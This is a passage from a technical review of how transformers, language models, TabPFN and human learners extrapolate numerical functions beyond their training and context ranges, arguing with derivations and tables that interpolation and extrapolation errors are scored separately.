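| Degree 9 after lower degrees | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| New compositions, such as sin(x²) | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The gains are very uneven. For degree 9, the uncertainty ranges of the two methods overlap. Supplying the correct anchor and change lowers the degree 9 error to 0.05, so choosing the wrong pair causes much of the remaining error.

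Ousherovitch and Wang also gave a standard network the true parameters of each function. Its error on quadratics was still 118,000, so the obstacle was evaluating the function outside the training range rather than identifying it.

These synthetic tests used MLPs, and the evidence on transformers comes from fine-tuned language models. In one task, the model had to predict whether a hidden subset of bits contained an odd number of ones. When trained on subsets of two to five bits, it reached 53% accuracy on subsets of six with standard fine-tuning, which is close to guessing, and 66% with the relational method.

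The method requires that the anchor and the change each occur in training, which limits how far a single step can go. In the example with lines, the largest change is 2, so one step reaches slopes up to 3 but not 10. For compositions and higher degrees, training also requires labels for how the functions are related. Ousherovitch and Wang acknowledge that the method cannot predict a function with no learnable relation to the training functions.

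### A rule with a missing entry

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, built a task that a model cannot solve by interpolation, that is, by predicting new cases from their similarity to training examples. Some critics hold that neural networks can only interpolate in this sense.

The task is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and update together in steps. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Gray excluded one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from the training loss, so the model never received the correct output for it.

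Suppose the missing pattern is 111, whose output is 1. The patterns that differ from it in one cell are 011, 101 and 110, and all of them give 0. Counting an output of 1 as +1 and an output of 0 as −1, a vote that weights each pattern by its similarity gives

$$-3w_1+3w_2-w_3\le 0$$

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights for patterns that differ in one, two and three cells. The weights cannot increase with distance, so the vote never favours the correct answer. Gray proves similar results for Gaussian processes and decision trees.

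A two-layer transformer could still find the missing output. It predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input to the next, so a wrong value for the missing pattern caused errors in neighbouring cells one step later, where the loss did apply. In short training runs, 8 of 80 models found the missing output. In longer runs on patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 did.

This refutes the claim that transformers can only predict by similarity to training examples. The model also extrapolated by the hull criterion, because 111 is a corner of a cube and lies outside the hull of the other seven corners. But the training data did determine the answer. Gray checked with an equation solver and found that two consecutive steps always fix the missing outputs, whereas one step never does. The transformer also learned the entry in its weights, over many training steps, so the experiment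 does not show that a model with fixed weights can work out an unfamiliar family of functions from a prompt.

Gray's second experiment comes closer to that. In each problem, the model saw one worked example of two unknown operations on whole numbers, such as XOR followed by OR, and had to apply the same operations with a new number. Training covered 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations. On four held-out pairs that Gray analysed in detail, average accuracy ranged from 28% to 73%, while nearest neighbours scored zero. Zhang and colleagues' term for this is intra-problem generalisation, because the model had practised combining operations, but not the held-out pair. The result depended on including the intermediate result in the training targets. When Gray removed it, accuracy on the best of the four pairs fell from 73% to 29%.

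## Language models and tabular prediction models

Most of the transformers described so far learned only from sampled functions and received each number as a numerical value. Two kinds of model in everyday use also predict values from examples in their context. Language models can do this when the examples are written as text. Tabular models, such as TabPFN from Prior Labs, take a table of rows with known answers and predict the answers for new rows. TabPFN's training closely resembles that of the small transformers, but the training of language models differs in almost every respect.

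### What changes when numbers are text

A small transformer represents the query 2,000 as 2,000 times a fixed vector, so a distant query can outweigh the context. A language model instead splits the number into tokens, short pieces of text that each have their own learned vector. A larger number is a longer sequence of familiar tokens, none of which has an unusually long vector.

A language model also writes its answer as text, not as a scalar readout. The final normalisation limits the scores it can give to tokens, but not the size of the number those tokens spell. For example, it can turn 7 into 70 or 7,000,000 by adding zeros. The theorem that bounds a scalar readout therefore does not limit the numbers a language model can write, although the model must still choose the right digits.

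Representing numbers as text also has a drawback, because language models train on cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability given to the correct token. If the answer is 100 and each number is a single token, putting the remaining probability on 99 gives the same loss as putting it on 700. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) lists this as a known limitation of language-model regression and names continuous representations of numbers and losses that account for numerical distance as remedies.

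For most language models, nobody outside the developer knows which functions and inputs the training text contained, so a tester usually can't tell whether a line with slope 40 is inside the pretraining function range. The model may also recognise a formula, or write and run a program that performs least squares. Its answer would then be exact at any distance, but it would be little evidence of what the network itself can learn from examples.

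### Regression tests on language models

Informal trials with GPT-3 in 2022 gave mixed results outside the range of the examples. The model continued noisy straight lines reasonably well, though its predictions worsened further out. It followed one quadratic beyond the examples but failed on another.

Later work was more systematic. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) credits Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023), among others, with showing that language models can learn continuous functions from a prompt. Vacareanu and colleagues (2024) found that, with suitable examples, language models could match or outperform some traditional regression methods.

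Akata and colleagues tested Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on functions drawn from Gaussian processes. The functions had one to four inputs, and each prompt held up to 49 noisy examples. As the number of examples grew, the models' errors approached those of Gaussian process regression and stayed well below the expected error of nearest-neighbour prediction.

This is mainly evidence about interpolation, because the queries and examples came from the same range, 0 to 29. With one input variable and 49 examples, only 4% of queries fall outside the range of the examples. Nearest neighbours is also a weak baseline here. In the published settings, the noise has the same variance as the function values. Nearest neighbours copies a neighbour's noise along with its value, so always predicting zero would do at least as well.

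#### Queries far outside the examples

In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave a language model two examples with inputs between −5 and 5 and told it whether the function was a straight line or a bell curve. They then asked for the function's value at 40 inputs in the same range and 40 well outside it, between 10 and 10,000, using a separate prompt for each query.

The predictions at large inputs were correctly close to zero for three bell curves and broadly continued the trend for three straight lines. In contrast, the predictions of Naim and colleagues' small transformers for distant queries settled at fixed values regardless of the context.

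The test was fairly easy, however. Two points and the word "linear" determine a line, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. For the bell curves, it only had to know that they fall to zero. Lei and Cooper also report these results as plots of six functions, without an error score. The plots show that a language model can extrapolate, but not how accurately or how often.

Naming the family supplies an assumption that the small transformers had to get from pretraining. In other tests by Lei and Cooper that kept the examples the same, naming the correct family improved the fit and naming a wrong one made it worse, so the wording alone caused the change.

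Even when the prompt said the function was a bell curve, GPT-4o's repeated predictions from two examples still rarely exceeded about 1, although much taller bell curves also pass through two points. This pattern resembles a boundary value, but it can't come from a bound on a scalar output, because the model could just as easily have written 5.

Well-known formulas may also be a poor test of learning from examples, because a language model may have learned about them in training. Lei and Cooper used GPT-4o's predictions to search for the best point of the Branin function, a standard test problem with two inputs. The prompt described it only as an unknown function. This search worked better than one guided by a Gaussian process, but the advantage disappeared when Lei and Cooper moved the function's best points and kept its general shape. GPT-4o's earlier success may therefore have depended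 partly on what it had learned about Branin in training.

### Fine-tuning LLaMA-3 on functions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether large-scale pretraining on text removes the difficulty with new combinations of functions. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 for 10,000 steps on prompts with 19 examples each. Each example was an input-output pair written as text, such as (−7, −70) or (34, −340), and the inputs were whole numbers between −40 and 40. The functions were absolute values and quadratics, and the tests used compositions, in which the output of one function becomes the input of another.

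The fine-tuned model learned new functions from the trained families, but it could learn a new composition from the prompt only when fine-tuning had included a few others. Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern in their small transformers, and they conclude that training on massive amounts of text did not remove the limitation.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the small models, because Zhang and colleagues show fitted curves for LLaMA-3 but no table of errors. It is also unclear how new the compositions were. The function in the published prompt, −10|x|, has no constant term. If none of the functions has one, composing the two families only produces more quadratics. For instance, applying 3x² to −10|x| gives 300x². The model would then have failed on an unfamiliar coefficient rather than a new kind of function.

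Fine-tuning may also have narrowed what the model could do. Ordinary text contains many formulas that combine functions, but 10,000 steps of training on simple functions could have left the model able to predict only those. Separating the two explanations would require running the same test on LLaMA-3 before fine-tuning.

de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a large study of language models that accounted for memorisation, pretraining, distribution shifts and the wording of prompts. With more and more examples in the prompt, accuracy depended less on which model was used, how the prompt was phrased and how the examples were distributed. But the models relied on regularities in the prompt, which made them sensitive to distribution shifts, especially with chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning. Accuracy also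 varied between tasks that were formally similar. De Wynter argues that in-context learning is a real form of learning with limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. The study is not specifically about numerical functions, so it supports the general pattern without showing where a fitted curve would fail.

### How TabPFN learns from synthetic tables

TabPFN developed directly from the prior-data fitted networks described earlier. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a version pretrained on more than 8 trillion tokens of data, all of it synthetic. To make a table, the developers sample a network of variables, each a random function of others plus noise. They then choose some variables as columns and another as the answer to predict. At test time, the rows with known answers are the context.

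Columns in real tables come in arbitrary units, so these models usually rescale each column first. Standard scaling subtracts a column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If a column is spread evenly from 0 to 10, a query of 20 becomes about 5.2. In units a hundred times smaller, the column runs from 0 to 1,000 and the query is 2,000, which also becomes about 5.2. Scaling both the inputs and the answers this way keeps the choice of units from affecting the model. It should prevent the failures that occurred when Garg and colleagues tripled every input, or when Naim and colleagues made every line steeper.

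Scaling doesn't bring a distant query closer to the table, and some transformations hide how far away it is. TabPFN-3 combines predictions from several copies of the table, each transformed differently. The transformations include standard scaling, soft clipping and quantile transformations. Soft clipping compresses extreme values. A simple quantile transformation replaces a value with its rank in the column, so any query above the largest known value gets the top rank, whether it is 20 or 2,000.

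#### A limitation that the pretraining tasks explain

*From Tables to Time* (2025) describes TabPFN-TS, a forecasting method built on the second version of TabPFN, and reports that the method continues trends poorly when future values lie outside the range of past ones. Its predictions stay within or close to that range.

The paper attributes this to how TabPFN v2 was pretrained. Each synthetic table was split at random into known rows and queries, so the query answers usually lay within the range of the known answers. If ties are impossible, a new answer has about a 2% chance of lying outside the range of 100 known ones, by the earlier calculation for fresh queries.

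If the pretraining tasks cause the limitation, different tasks should reduce it. For TabPFN-3, Prior Labs added tasks whose queries come from a different distribution than the known rows. The developers say this moves the model from "pure interpolation to extrapolation", an ability they say most other tabular models lack. Their direct evidence is a plot of a simple example. TabPFN-3 also beat tree-based methods on four large regression data sets where the test rows came later in time than the known ones. This shift is realistic, but the combined score does not separate answers inside the earlier range from those outside it.

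### An independent test above the range of the table

In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made that separation for earlier versions of TabPFN. They turned 100 grade-school word problems and 14 competition problems into programs, varied the numbers, and recorded the inputs and answers in tables. One of their examples is the final price of an item after a discount and tax. The tables have no noise, so a model that finds the rule can answer every query exactly.

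In the main test, each model received 102 rows with known answers and 26 queries. Cheng and colleagues chose ordinary queries at random and high queries by holding out the fifth of rows with the highest answers. On the grade-school tasks, 96% of the high queries had an answer above every known one, but 82% had all their main inputs within the known ranges. The high queries therefore test extrapolation in the answer much more than in the inputs. This is similar to evaluating the line 9x at an ordinary input where its value is unusually large.

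They counted a prediction as exact if it rounded to the correct whole number. They also calculated R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean of the queries' true answers. The table gives results for the grade-school tasks.

| Method | Exact, ordinary queries | Exact, high queries | Median R², high queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 25.3% | 3.8% | −1.34 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
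| XGBoost | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| Least squares, linear | 17.2% | 14.7% | −0.76 |
| PySR | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.6% | 39.2% | −1.25 |
| Always giving the largest known answer | 1.0% | 3.9% | −1.67 |

TabPFN v2 did little better than always predicting the largest known answer, which fits the limitation in forecasting. Version 2.5 followed the trend much better. Its predictions did not simply flatten at the largest known answer, so this flattening is not inevitable in tabular transformers.

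But TabPFN v2.5 rarely found the exact rule. On the 14 tasks where the answer is a linear function of the inputs, it answered 34% of high queries correctly, while least squares answered all of them correctly. Increasing the total number of rows from 128 to 2,048 raised TabPFN v2.5's accuracy from 39.5% to 62% on ordinary queries, but only from 7.8% to 8.2% on high queries.

Exact accuracy is a stricter score than R². If every prediction is too high by 1, exact accuracy is zero, but R² can still be close to 1 when the answers are widely spread. An R² of 0.76 might be useful for forecasting sales, but it would not be useful for calculating a tax bill.

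The rows usually contained enough information to find the rule. PySR, a program that searches for a formula, answered every high query correctly in 72 of the 100 tasks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that TabPFN's failures come from its bias towards certain kinds of function, not from a lack of data. The extrapolation was also mild. If the answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the known ones would stop at 80 and the answers to the queries would lie between 80 and 100.

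#### A language model on the same tables

GPT-OSS-120B, a language model from OpenAI, received the tables as text. It answered 39% of high queries exactly, compared with 9% for TabPFN v2.5 on the same tasks. The two models were close on ordinary queries.

It answered every high query correctly in 32 tasks and got none right in 49, as one would expect from a model that either finds a formula or does not. It also did much better on tasks that multiply their inputs (82%) than on linear ones (36%), although both follow simple rules. In the tasks where it failed completely, its errors were often very large, which explains the negative R² in the table. The scoring also treats a reply of "unknown" as a prediction of zero.

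The comparison with TabPFN is somewhat uneven because the language model's text prompts contained information that may have helped it guess the rule: the column names and a task label such as "gsm8k-000007", which names the published collection of problems. Still, the language model often extrapolated exactly without fine-tuning on these functions, so the failure of the fine-tuned LLaMA-3 does not reflect a general limit of language models.

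On the competition problems, no method answered more than about 18% of the high queries, and TabPFN v2.5 answered none.

### Which findings carry over

The dependence on pretraining tasks carries over most clearly to tabular models. TabPFN v2 was pretrained almost entirely on queries inside the range of the known answers, and its predictions stayed near that range. In tabular models too, accuracy on ordinary queries is a poor guide to accuracy outside the range, since adding rows improved the first far more than the second.

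The levels at which the small transformers' predictions flattened do not carry over to language models or tabular models. A language model has no scalar readout to limit the numbers it writes. In a tabular model that rescales its answers, any limit changes with the units of the table, so a steep function alone need not cause trouble. A very distant query still might cause trouble, because its scaled value is unlike anything in the table.

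How the newest tabular models extrapolate is largely an open question. Cheng and colleagues tested TabPFN versions 2 and 2.5, not TabPFN-3, and moved the answers out of range more than the inputs. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, cite a report on a later version, TabPFN-3.5, and describe understanding when TabPFN succeeds or fails as an open problem.

The literature lacks an experiment that scores language models on many unfamiliar functions at increasing distances from the examples, without naming the function family or letting the model run code. The tests of distant queries and high answers used GPT-OSS-120B and other models that are no longer among the strongest, so their failures are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

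## Why interpolation and extrapolation are scored separately

In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, extra rows helped TabPFN v2.5 with ordinary queries but hardly helped with queries with unusually high answers. An equal-weight average of the two scores would have risen from 24% to 35%, concealing the failure to extrapolate.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument for separate scores is that many rules agree inside a range and differ outside it, but fresh random queries seldom leave the range, so a pooled average cannot distinguish the rules. There is an objection to each of these three steps.

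A function is analytic if a power series gives its values near every point. If two analytic functions match on an interval, they match on the whole line. The prediction of a GPT-2-style transformer is an analytic function of the query, and the final normalisation bounds it, so it cannot match a sloping line exactly on any interval. A precise enough interpolation test would therefore reveal the difference, but in practice the difference can be too small to measure. Hagiwara's hand-built network follows a line to about one part in 100 million when its answer is near 1, yet its output can never exceed about 7,071.

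How often a fresh query falls outside the context range depends on the input dimension and the number of examples. With one-dimensional inputs, the share is 2/(k + 1) after k examples, or about 5% after 40. With twenty-dimensional inputs, nearly every query lies outside the convex hull of the context. Scoring the two regimes separately may also be artificial in practice. Zhang and colleagues point out that real applications rarely train a model on some combinations of functions and use it on entirely different ones, because both stages usually involve a diverse mixture. For such applications, the relevant score is the one on the mixture. Naim and colleagues, by contrast, call distribution shift routine in deployed systems and warn that the errors it causes may be hard to notice. Neither group measures how often such shifts happen, so the right weight for extrapolation depends on the application.

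The last step follows from how averages work. If a share p of the queries lies outside the range, the pooled error is

$$E=(1-p)\,E_{\text{in}}+p\,E_{\text{out}}$$

When p, the share of tests outside the range, is 5%, a model with an error of 0.01 everywhere gets the same score as a model with no error inside the range and an error of 0.2 outside it. A pooled score can still expose a failure, because squared errors far outside the range can be large enough to dominate the average. But which model scores better then depends on p, which the experimenter chooses. For example, Naim and colleagues pretrained one model on lines with a range of ±1 and another on lines with a range of ±10. If the tests at spreads of 1 and 10 are mixed, the ±10 model has the lower error once prompts from the second test make up 0.5% of the total.

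### A line that stops at 1

Suppose the true function is f(x) = x. A model predicts it exactly between −1 and 1, but returns 1 for every input above 1 and −1 for every input below −1. The test inputs are drawn uniformly between −s and s, where s is at least 1.

The error is zero inside the range and x − 1 at an input x above 1. The two sides are symmetric, so

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{2s}\cdot 2\int_1^s (x-1)^2\,dx=\frac{(s-1)^3}{3s}$$

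The average squared target is s²/3. Dividing by it gives

$$\text{NMSE}=\left(\frac{s-1}{s}\right)^3$$

| s | Queries beyond ±1 | MSE | NMSE | NMSE, queries beyond ±1 only | Answers within 0.1 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | none to score | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 55% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.89 | 0.296 | 0.308 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% | 24.3 | 0.729 | 0.730 | 11% |

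Every row shows the same model, but it would look perfect in a test that stopped at s = 1 and only somewhat better than always answering zero in a test that went to s = 10. The result also depends on the metric. At s = 2, the model accounts for 87.5% of the variation in the targets, but only 55% of its answers are within 0.1 of the truth.

Even a separate score can fail to reveal the problem when queries are only just outside the range. At s = 1.1 the pooled NMSE is 0.00075, close to the 0.0006 that Garg and colleagues' transformer achieved on familiar prompts. The NMSE for the queries beyond ±1 alone is still only 0.003, because none of them is far enough out for the flat prediction to be very wrong.

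In the wide tests, the pooled score and the separate extrapolation score are almost equal, because the large targets outside the range dominate both. The split is still useful there because it also gives a score for queries inside the range. For example, a model that always predicts 0.65x has an NMSE of 0.12 at every width. At s = 2, its pooled score is almost the same as the clipped model's, although it is wrong at practically every query and the clipped model is wrong at only half of them.

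*Convolutional neural networks for atomistic systems* (2017) describes a case of clipping, in which networks returned the nearest endpoint of the range in their training data whenever the true value was outside it. The original test set had the same range as the training set, so it could not reveal the clipping.

### Is the collapse a cliff?

Naim and colleagues describe an abrupt, cliff-shaped collapse, but how abrupt a collapse looks can depend heavily on the plot's axis. On an ordinary axis, the clipped model's NMSE starts out flat at s = 1 and rises smoothly. With a constant error of 0.00002 added (the NMSE of Naim and colleagues' model for straight lines on familiar functions), it rises about 6,000-fold between s = 1 and s = 2 but only about sixfold between s = 2 and s = 10, so on a logarithmic axis the curve looks like a cliff followed by a plateau.

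A model that failed abruptly outside the training range would score much worse than the transformer. Suppose a model predicts a line a + bx perfectly when both coefficients are between −1 and 1, and predicts zero otherwise. If the test coefficients are uniform between −s and s, its NMSE is 1 − 1/s⁴, which is 0.94 at s = 2. The transformer's NMSE at s = 2 was 0.02, below the clipped model's 0.125.

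Each point on these curves averages over lines of every size up to s, so none of the curves shows how suddenly the error grows as a single line gets steeper.

### What a doubled range contains

When the coefficients a and b are independent and uniform between −2 and 2, each has a 50% chance of lying between −1 and 1. Both lie in that range in a quarter of the test lines, so those lines could have come from pretraining even though the test distribution is new. Exactly one coefficient is outside the range in half of the lines, and both are outside in the remaining quarter.

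Even less of the test is new when measured by the size of the function values. Pretraining values lie between −2 and 2. For a given bx, the chance that a + bx falls outside this range is |bx|/4, and |bx| averages 0.5. Therefore, only one test value in eight falls outside the range, although three lines in four have a coefficient outside its pretraining range.

The familiar quarter of the test lines lowers a squared-error score only slightly, because their coefficients are small and they contribute only a sixteenth of the average squared target. One can estimate the score without them from the published averages. The number of lines in a test is proportional to s², so multiplying each MSE by s² and subtracting gives the error for the lines in between. For lines whose larger coefficient is between 2 and 3 in absolute value, the transformer's NMSE is about 0.19, compared with 0.15 for all lines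 up to 3.

Accuracy is much more sensitive to the mixture. A model that is right on every familiar line and wrong on all others would score 25% at a spread of 2 and 1% at a spread of 10.

### How people extrapolate

Psychologists faced the same problem when studying how people learn functions from examples. A learner might store the examples and answer with the output of the most similar one, which produces flat predictions outside the range of the examples, like those of the clipped model. Or the learner might work out a rule and apply it to new inputs. Both strategies can do well on familiar inputs.

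*Extrapolation* (DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel, 1997) separated interpolation from extrapolation by also testing people outside the training range. In the experiment, 108 students saw a bar representing the amount of an unknown substance, from 0 to 100, and adjusted another bar, from 0 to 250, to predict the level of arousal it would cause. Each student learned a linear, exponential or quadratic function. In 200 training trials with feedback, the amounts were always between 30 and 70. The students then completed 45 trials without feedback, with 15 new amounts below that range, 15 inside it and 15 above it.

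By the end of training, the students' average error was 2.4 units for the amounts they had trained on and 3.2 for new amounts inside the training range, so they interpolated almost as well as they remembered. Outside the range, their predictions moved in the right direction and went far beyond the answers they had learned, but the errors were larger and systematic. The predictions were too low for the straight line and too high for the two curves.

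The averages also hid different kinds of learner. Of the 36 students who learned the quadratic, 29 extrapolated at both ends and five only at the low end. The other two gave flat predictions close to answers from training. DeLosh and colleagues note that training and interpolation scores alone would not have shown these differences.

The same was true of the theories. They fitted four models to the last 50 training trials, and each matched the students' average answers to within 1.2 units. The models differed clearly only outside the range:

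- Two rule-based models fitted polynomials, one of them after taking logarithms. Neither reproduced the students' pattern of errors.
- A purely associative model barely went beyond the answers from training.
- A hybrid model came closest. It recalls the answer for the nearest training input and continues from there in a straight line, using the slope between neighbouring examples.

The quadratic was 210 − (x − 50)²/12. If a learner remembers its values at 65 and 70, about 191 and 177, a straight line through them reaches 89 at an input of 100, where the true value is about 2. The students who extrapolated at both ends gave an average answer of 81 at the top of the range. *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation* (McDaniel and Busemeyer, 2005) also found support for a hybrid in later, more rigorous tests.

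Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) explain in *A rational model of function learning* that researchers turned to extrapolation because quite different models can show similar patterns of interpolation error. In their comparison, an associative model, a model built from polynomials and one built from Fourier series all had average correlations of 0.97 or more with human errors within experiments. Interpolation still helped tell the models apart, because across all the experiments together the correlation was 0.83 for the associative model and 0.45 for the other two.

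Extrapolation also depends more on what the learner believed beforehand. People tend to expect straight lines with a positive slope that pass through zero. In one experiment that Lucas and colleagues describe, each participant learned from the previous participant's answers. Whatever data the first participant saw, later answers tended towards a line with slope 1 and intercept 0. A transformer also has prior expectations, but they come from its pretraining distribution, which the experimenter knows exactly.

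*Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) describes a similar split among people learning a V-shaped function. All participants interpolated accurately, but only some extrapolated. Herzog and Goldwater then gave people five learning tasks and three tests of working memory. They found a general tendency to learn either rules or examples that was unrelated to working memory. Either strategy can lead to near-perfect training scores, so we can't tell from a good training score which strategy a learner used.

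A poor extrapolation score is also ambiguous. *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* argues that people who cannot reproduce a function exactly may still understand it. For example, they may know that a relationship is a straight line but misjudge the slope. Similarly, a model's large error at a distant query could come from the wrong family of functions or from slightly wrong coefficients, and a plot of the predictions is needed to tell which.

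### Separate scores for neural networks

*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) carries the psychologists' split over to a meta-learned model, whose errors it reports separately for interpolation and extrapolation. Research on neural processes had adopted separate scores earlier. *Meta-Learning Stationary Stochastic Process Prediction with Convolutional Neural Processes* (2020) uses three, for models trained on inputs between −2 and 2:

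| Score | Context inputs | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation within the training range | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| Interpolation beyond the training range | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
| Extrapolation beyond the training range | −2 to 2 | −4 to −2 and 2 to 4 |

This design distinguishes a prompt that has shifted as a whole from a query that has moved away from its context. A translation-equivariant model should handle the shifted prompt but may fail on the distant query. Chen and colleagues instead report a single log-likelihood for each synthetic task and show the regions outside the training range only in example plots.

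None of the three scores isolates queries that are outside the context range but inside the pretraining range, such as a query at 1.8 after examples between −1 and 1. The tests labelled interpolation also include many queries outside the context range. The number of examples in each context is chosen uniformly from 0 to 10, so by the 2/(k + 1) rule, this happens for about 40% of the queries that have at least one example.

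*Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance* (2019) uses separate ranges for training and testing. For example, networks train on numbers between 1 and 2 and are tested on numbers between 2 and 6. The paper uses validation data from the training range to choose which stage of training to report, so the stage isn't chosen for how well it extrapolates. The pairs of ranges differ in how far networks must extrapolate. Test numbers are at most twice the largest training number when networks train on 10–20 and are tested on 20–40, but up to ten times the largest when they train on 0.1–0.2 and are tested on 0.2–2.

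Plotting accuracy across inputs can reveal more than a single score for everything outside the training range. In *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension* (2022), a transformer learned to add two numbers between 500 and 1,500. A plot of its accuracy on other pairs showed that it succeeded on some of them, but only where the sum was between 1,000 and 3,000, the range of sums in training. The limit was therefore set by the outputs rather than the inputs. The paper's explanation is that predicting numbers outside the range of training sums never helped to reduce the training loss. A single average over all unfamiliar pairs would have hidden this limit by combining pairs with familiar sums and pairs with unfamiliar ones.

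### The case against a strict split

Strictly separating interpolation from extrapolation requires a boundary, and there is no agreed boundary when the inputs have many dimensions. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) uses the convex hull of the training inputs, so the two categories don't overlap and the outputs aren't considered. This definition doesn't fit the addition experiment well, because the limit in that experiment was on the outputs.

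*Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) uses a box instead, so a case counts as extrapolation if at least one coordinate is outside its training range. With 40 Gaussian context points in 20 dimensions, the two definitions classify more than a third of fresh queries differently. A fresh query is inside the range of each coordinate with probability 39/41, so it is inside the box with probability (39/41)²⁰, or 37%. The probability that it is inside the convex hull is below 0.5%.

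Bonnasse-Gahot found that better networks had internal representations with fewer intrinsic dimensions. Drawing the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation in those representations could therefore make the same test image count as interpolation for one network and extrapolation for another. The two networks' interpolation scores would then cover different images, as would their extrapolation scores.

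*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats the two as parts of a continuum. It takes two training inputs x₋ and x₊ and considers all the points on the line through them:

$$x(s)=s\,x_{+}+(1-s)\,x_{-}$$

Values of s between 0 and 1 are interpolation, and all others are extrapolation. If the training inputs are 0 and 1, s is the query. A strict split puts 1.01 in the same category as 100 and in a different one from 0.99, even though 1.01 is much closer to 0.99. The same problem arises at the clipped model's boundary, since its error just beyond 1 is tiny.

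Distance is a better guide in such cases, but it is not reliable either. When Garg and colleagues shrank all test inputs to a third of their usual length, a test input was typically about 4.7 from a pretraining input, while two pretraining inputs are typically 6.3 apart. The short inputs were closer to the pretraining data than ordinary inputs are, yet the model had its worst NMSE on them. For periodic functions, a query a full period away can be easier than a query half a period away. Anyone who plots results against distance therefore needs to justify the distance measure they use.

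These objections are reasons to doubt that the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation is a natural one, but they don't rule out reporting more than one score. The boundary is exact when there is one input and pretraining is uniform, and a tester working with many inputs can still compare queries at several stated distances.

### Comparing the test designs

Plotting **error against distance** is the most direct way to find where a prediction goes wrong. Garg and colleagues fixed the context, moved the query along a random direction, and marked the interval that contains 99% of pretraining input lengths. The prediction stayed close to the true line near that interval. For the clipped model, such a plot would show the bend at 1. But Garg and colleagues plotted only three random prompts, which may be unrepresentative, so the average error over many prompts is needed too. They also moved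 only the query, so their plots don't show what happens when the context moves.

**Heat maps** vary two things at once, usually the spread of the inputs and the spread of the coefficients. They can show that two mild shifts are harmful together, but each cell is still a pooled average. In the maps for straight lines from Naim and colleagues, when both ranges are doubled, the query and the line are both familiar in one case out of eight. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, the colour scales also differ between maps, so the same shade stands for different errors in different models.

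**Disjoint ranges** avoid this overlap. For example, Naim and colleagues tested inputs between −1 and 0, all of which were unfamiliar. However, a single average over such a range does not show whether the model fails at the edge nearest the training range or only farther out. Scoring several narrow bands separately would avoid the overlap and also show, as a distance plot does, how error changes with distance.

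**Equivariance tests** examine how the model's answers change with the prompt. If a model clips its outputs at ±1 and a tester multiplies the values of f(x) = x by α, for inputs between −1 and 1, the scale-response ratio is

$$r(\alpha)=\frac{2\alpha-1}{\alpha^2}$$

The ratio is 0.75 at α = 2 and 0.19 at α = 10, while for least squares it stays at 1. Computing the ratio doesn't require the correct answers, so it is useful when the true function is unknown. But a ratio of 1 is weak evidence of good extrapolation, since nearest neighbours also has a ratio of exactly 1.

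Using a baseline matched to the ideal predictor changes which results count as failures. On steep lines, Naim and colleagues' transformer did worse than least squares but better than the best line within the range of functions it was pretrained on. A report that gives only one of these comparisons can mislead readers about the other.

### What a report has to state

A claim that a model can or cannot extrapolate is interpretable only if the report gives:

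- the pretraining distributions of functions and inputs, with a stated cutoff if they are unbounded;
- the number and range of the context inputs, and the position of the query relative to them;
- which ranges the test leaves (context, pretraining inputs or pretraining functions), what share of cases leaves each, and whether the function family is new;
- the error inside and outside each range, with the outside error at several distances;
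- the exact metric, including what it divides by, and the score for always answering zero on the same prompts;
- the errors of an exact classical method and of the best predictor for the pretraining distribution;
- the variation between separately trained copies of the model, and how the tester chose the copy and the stage of training.
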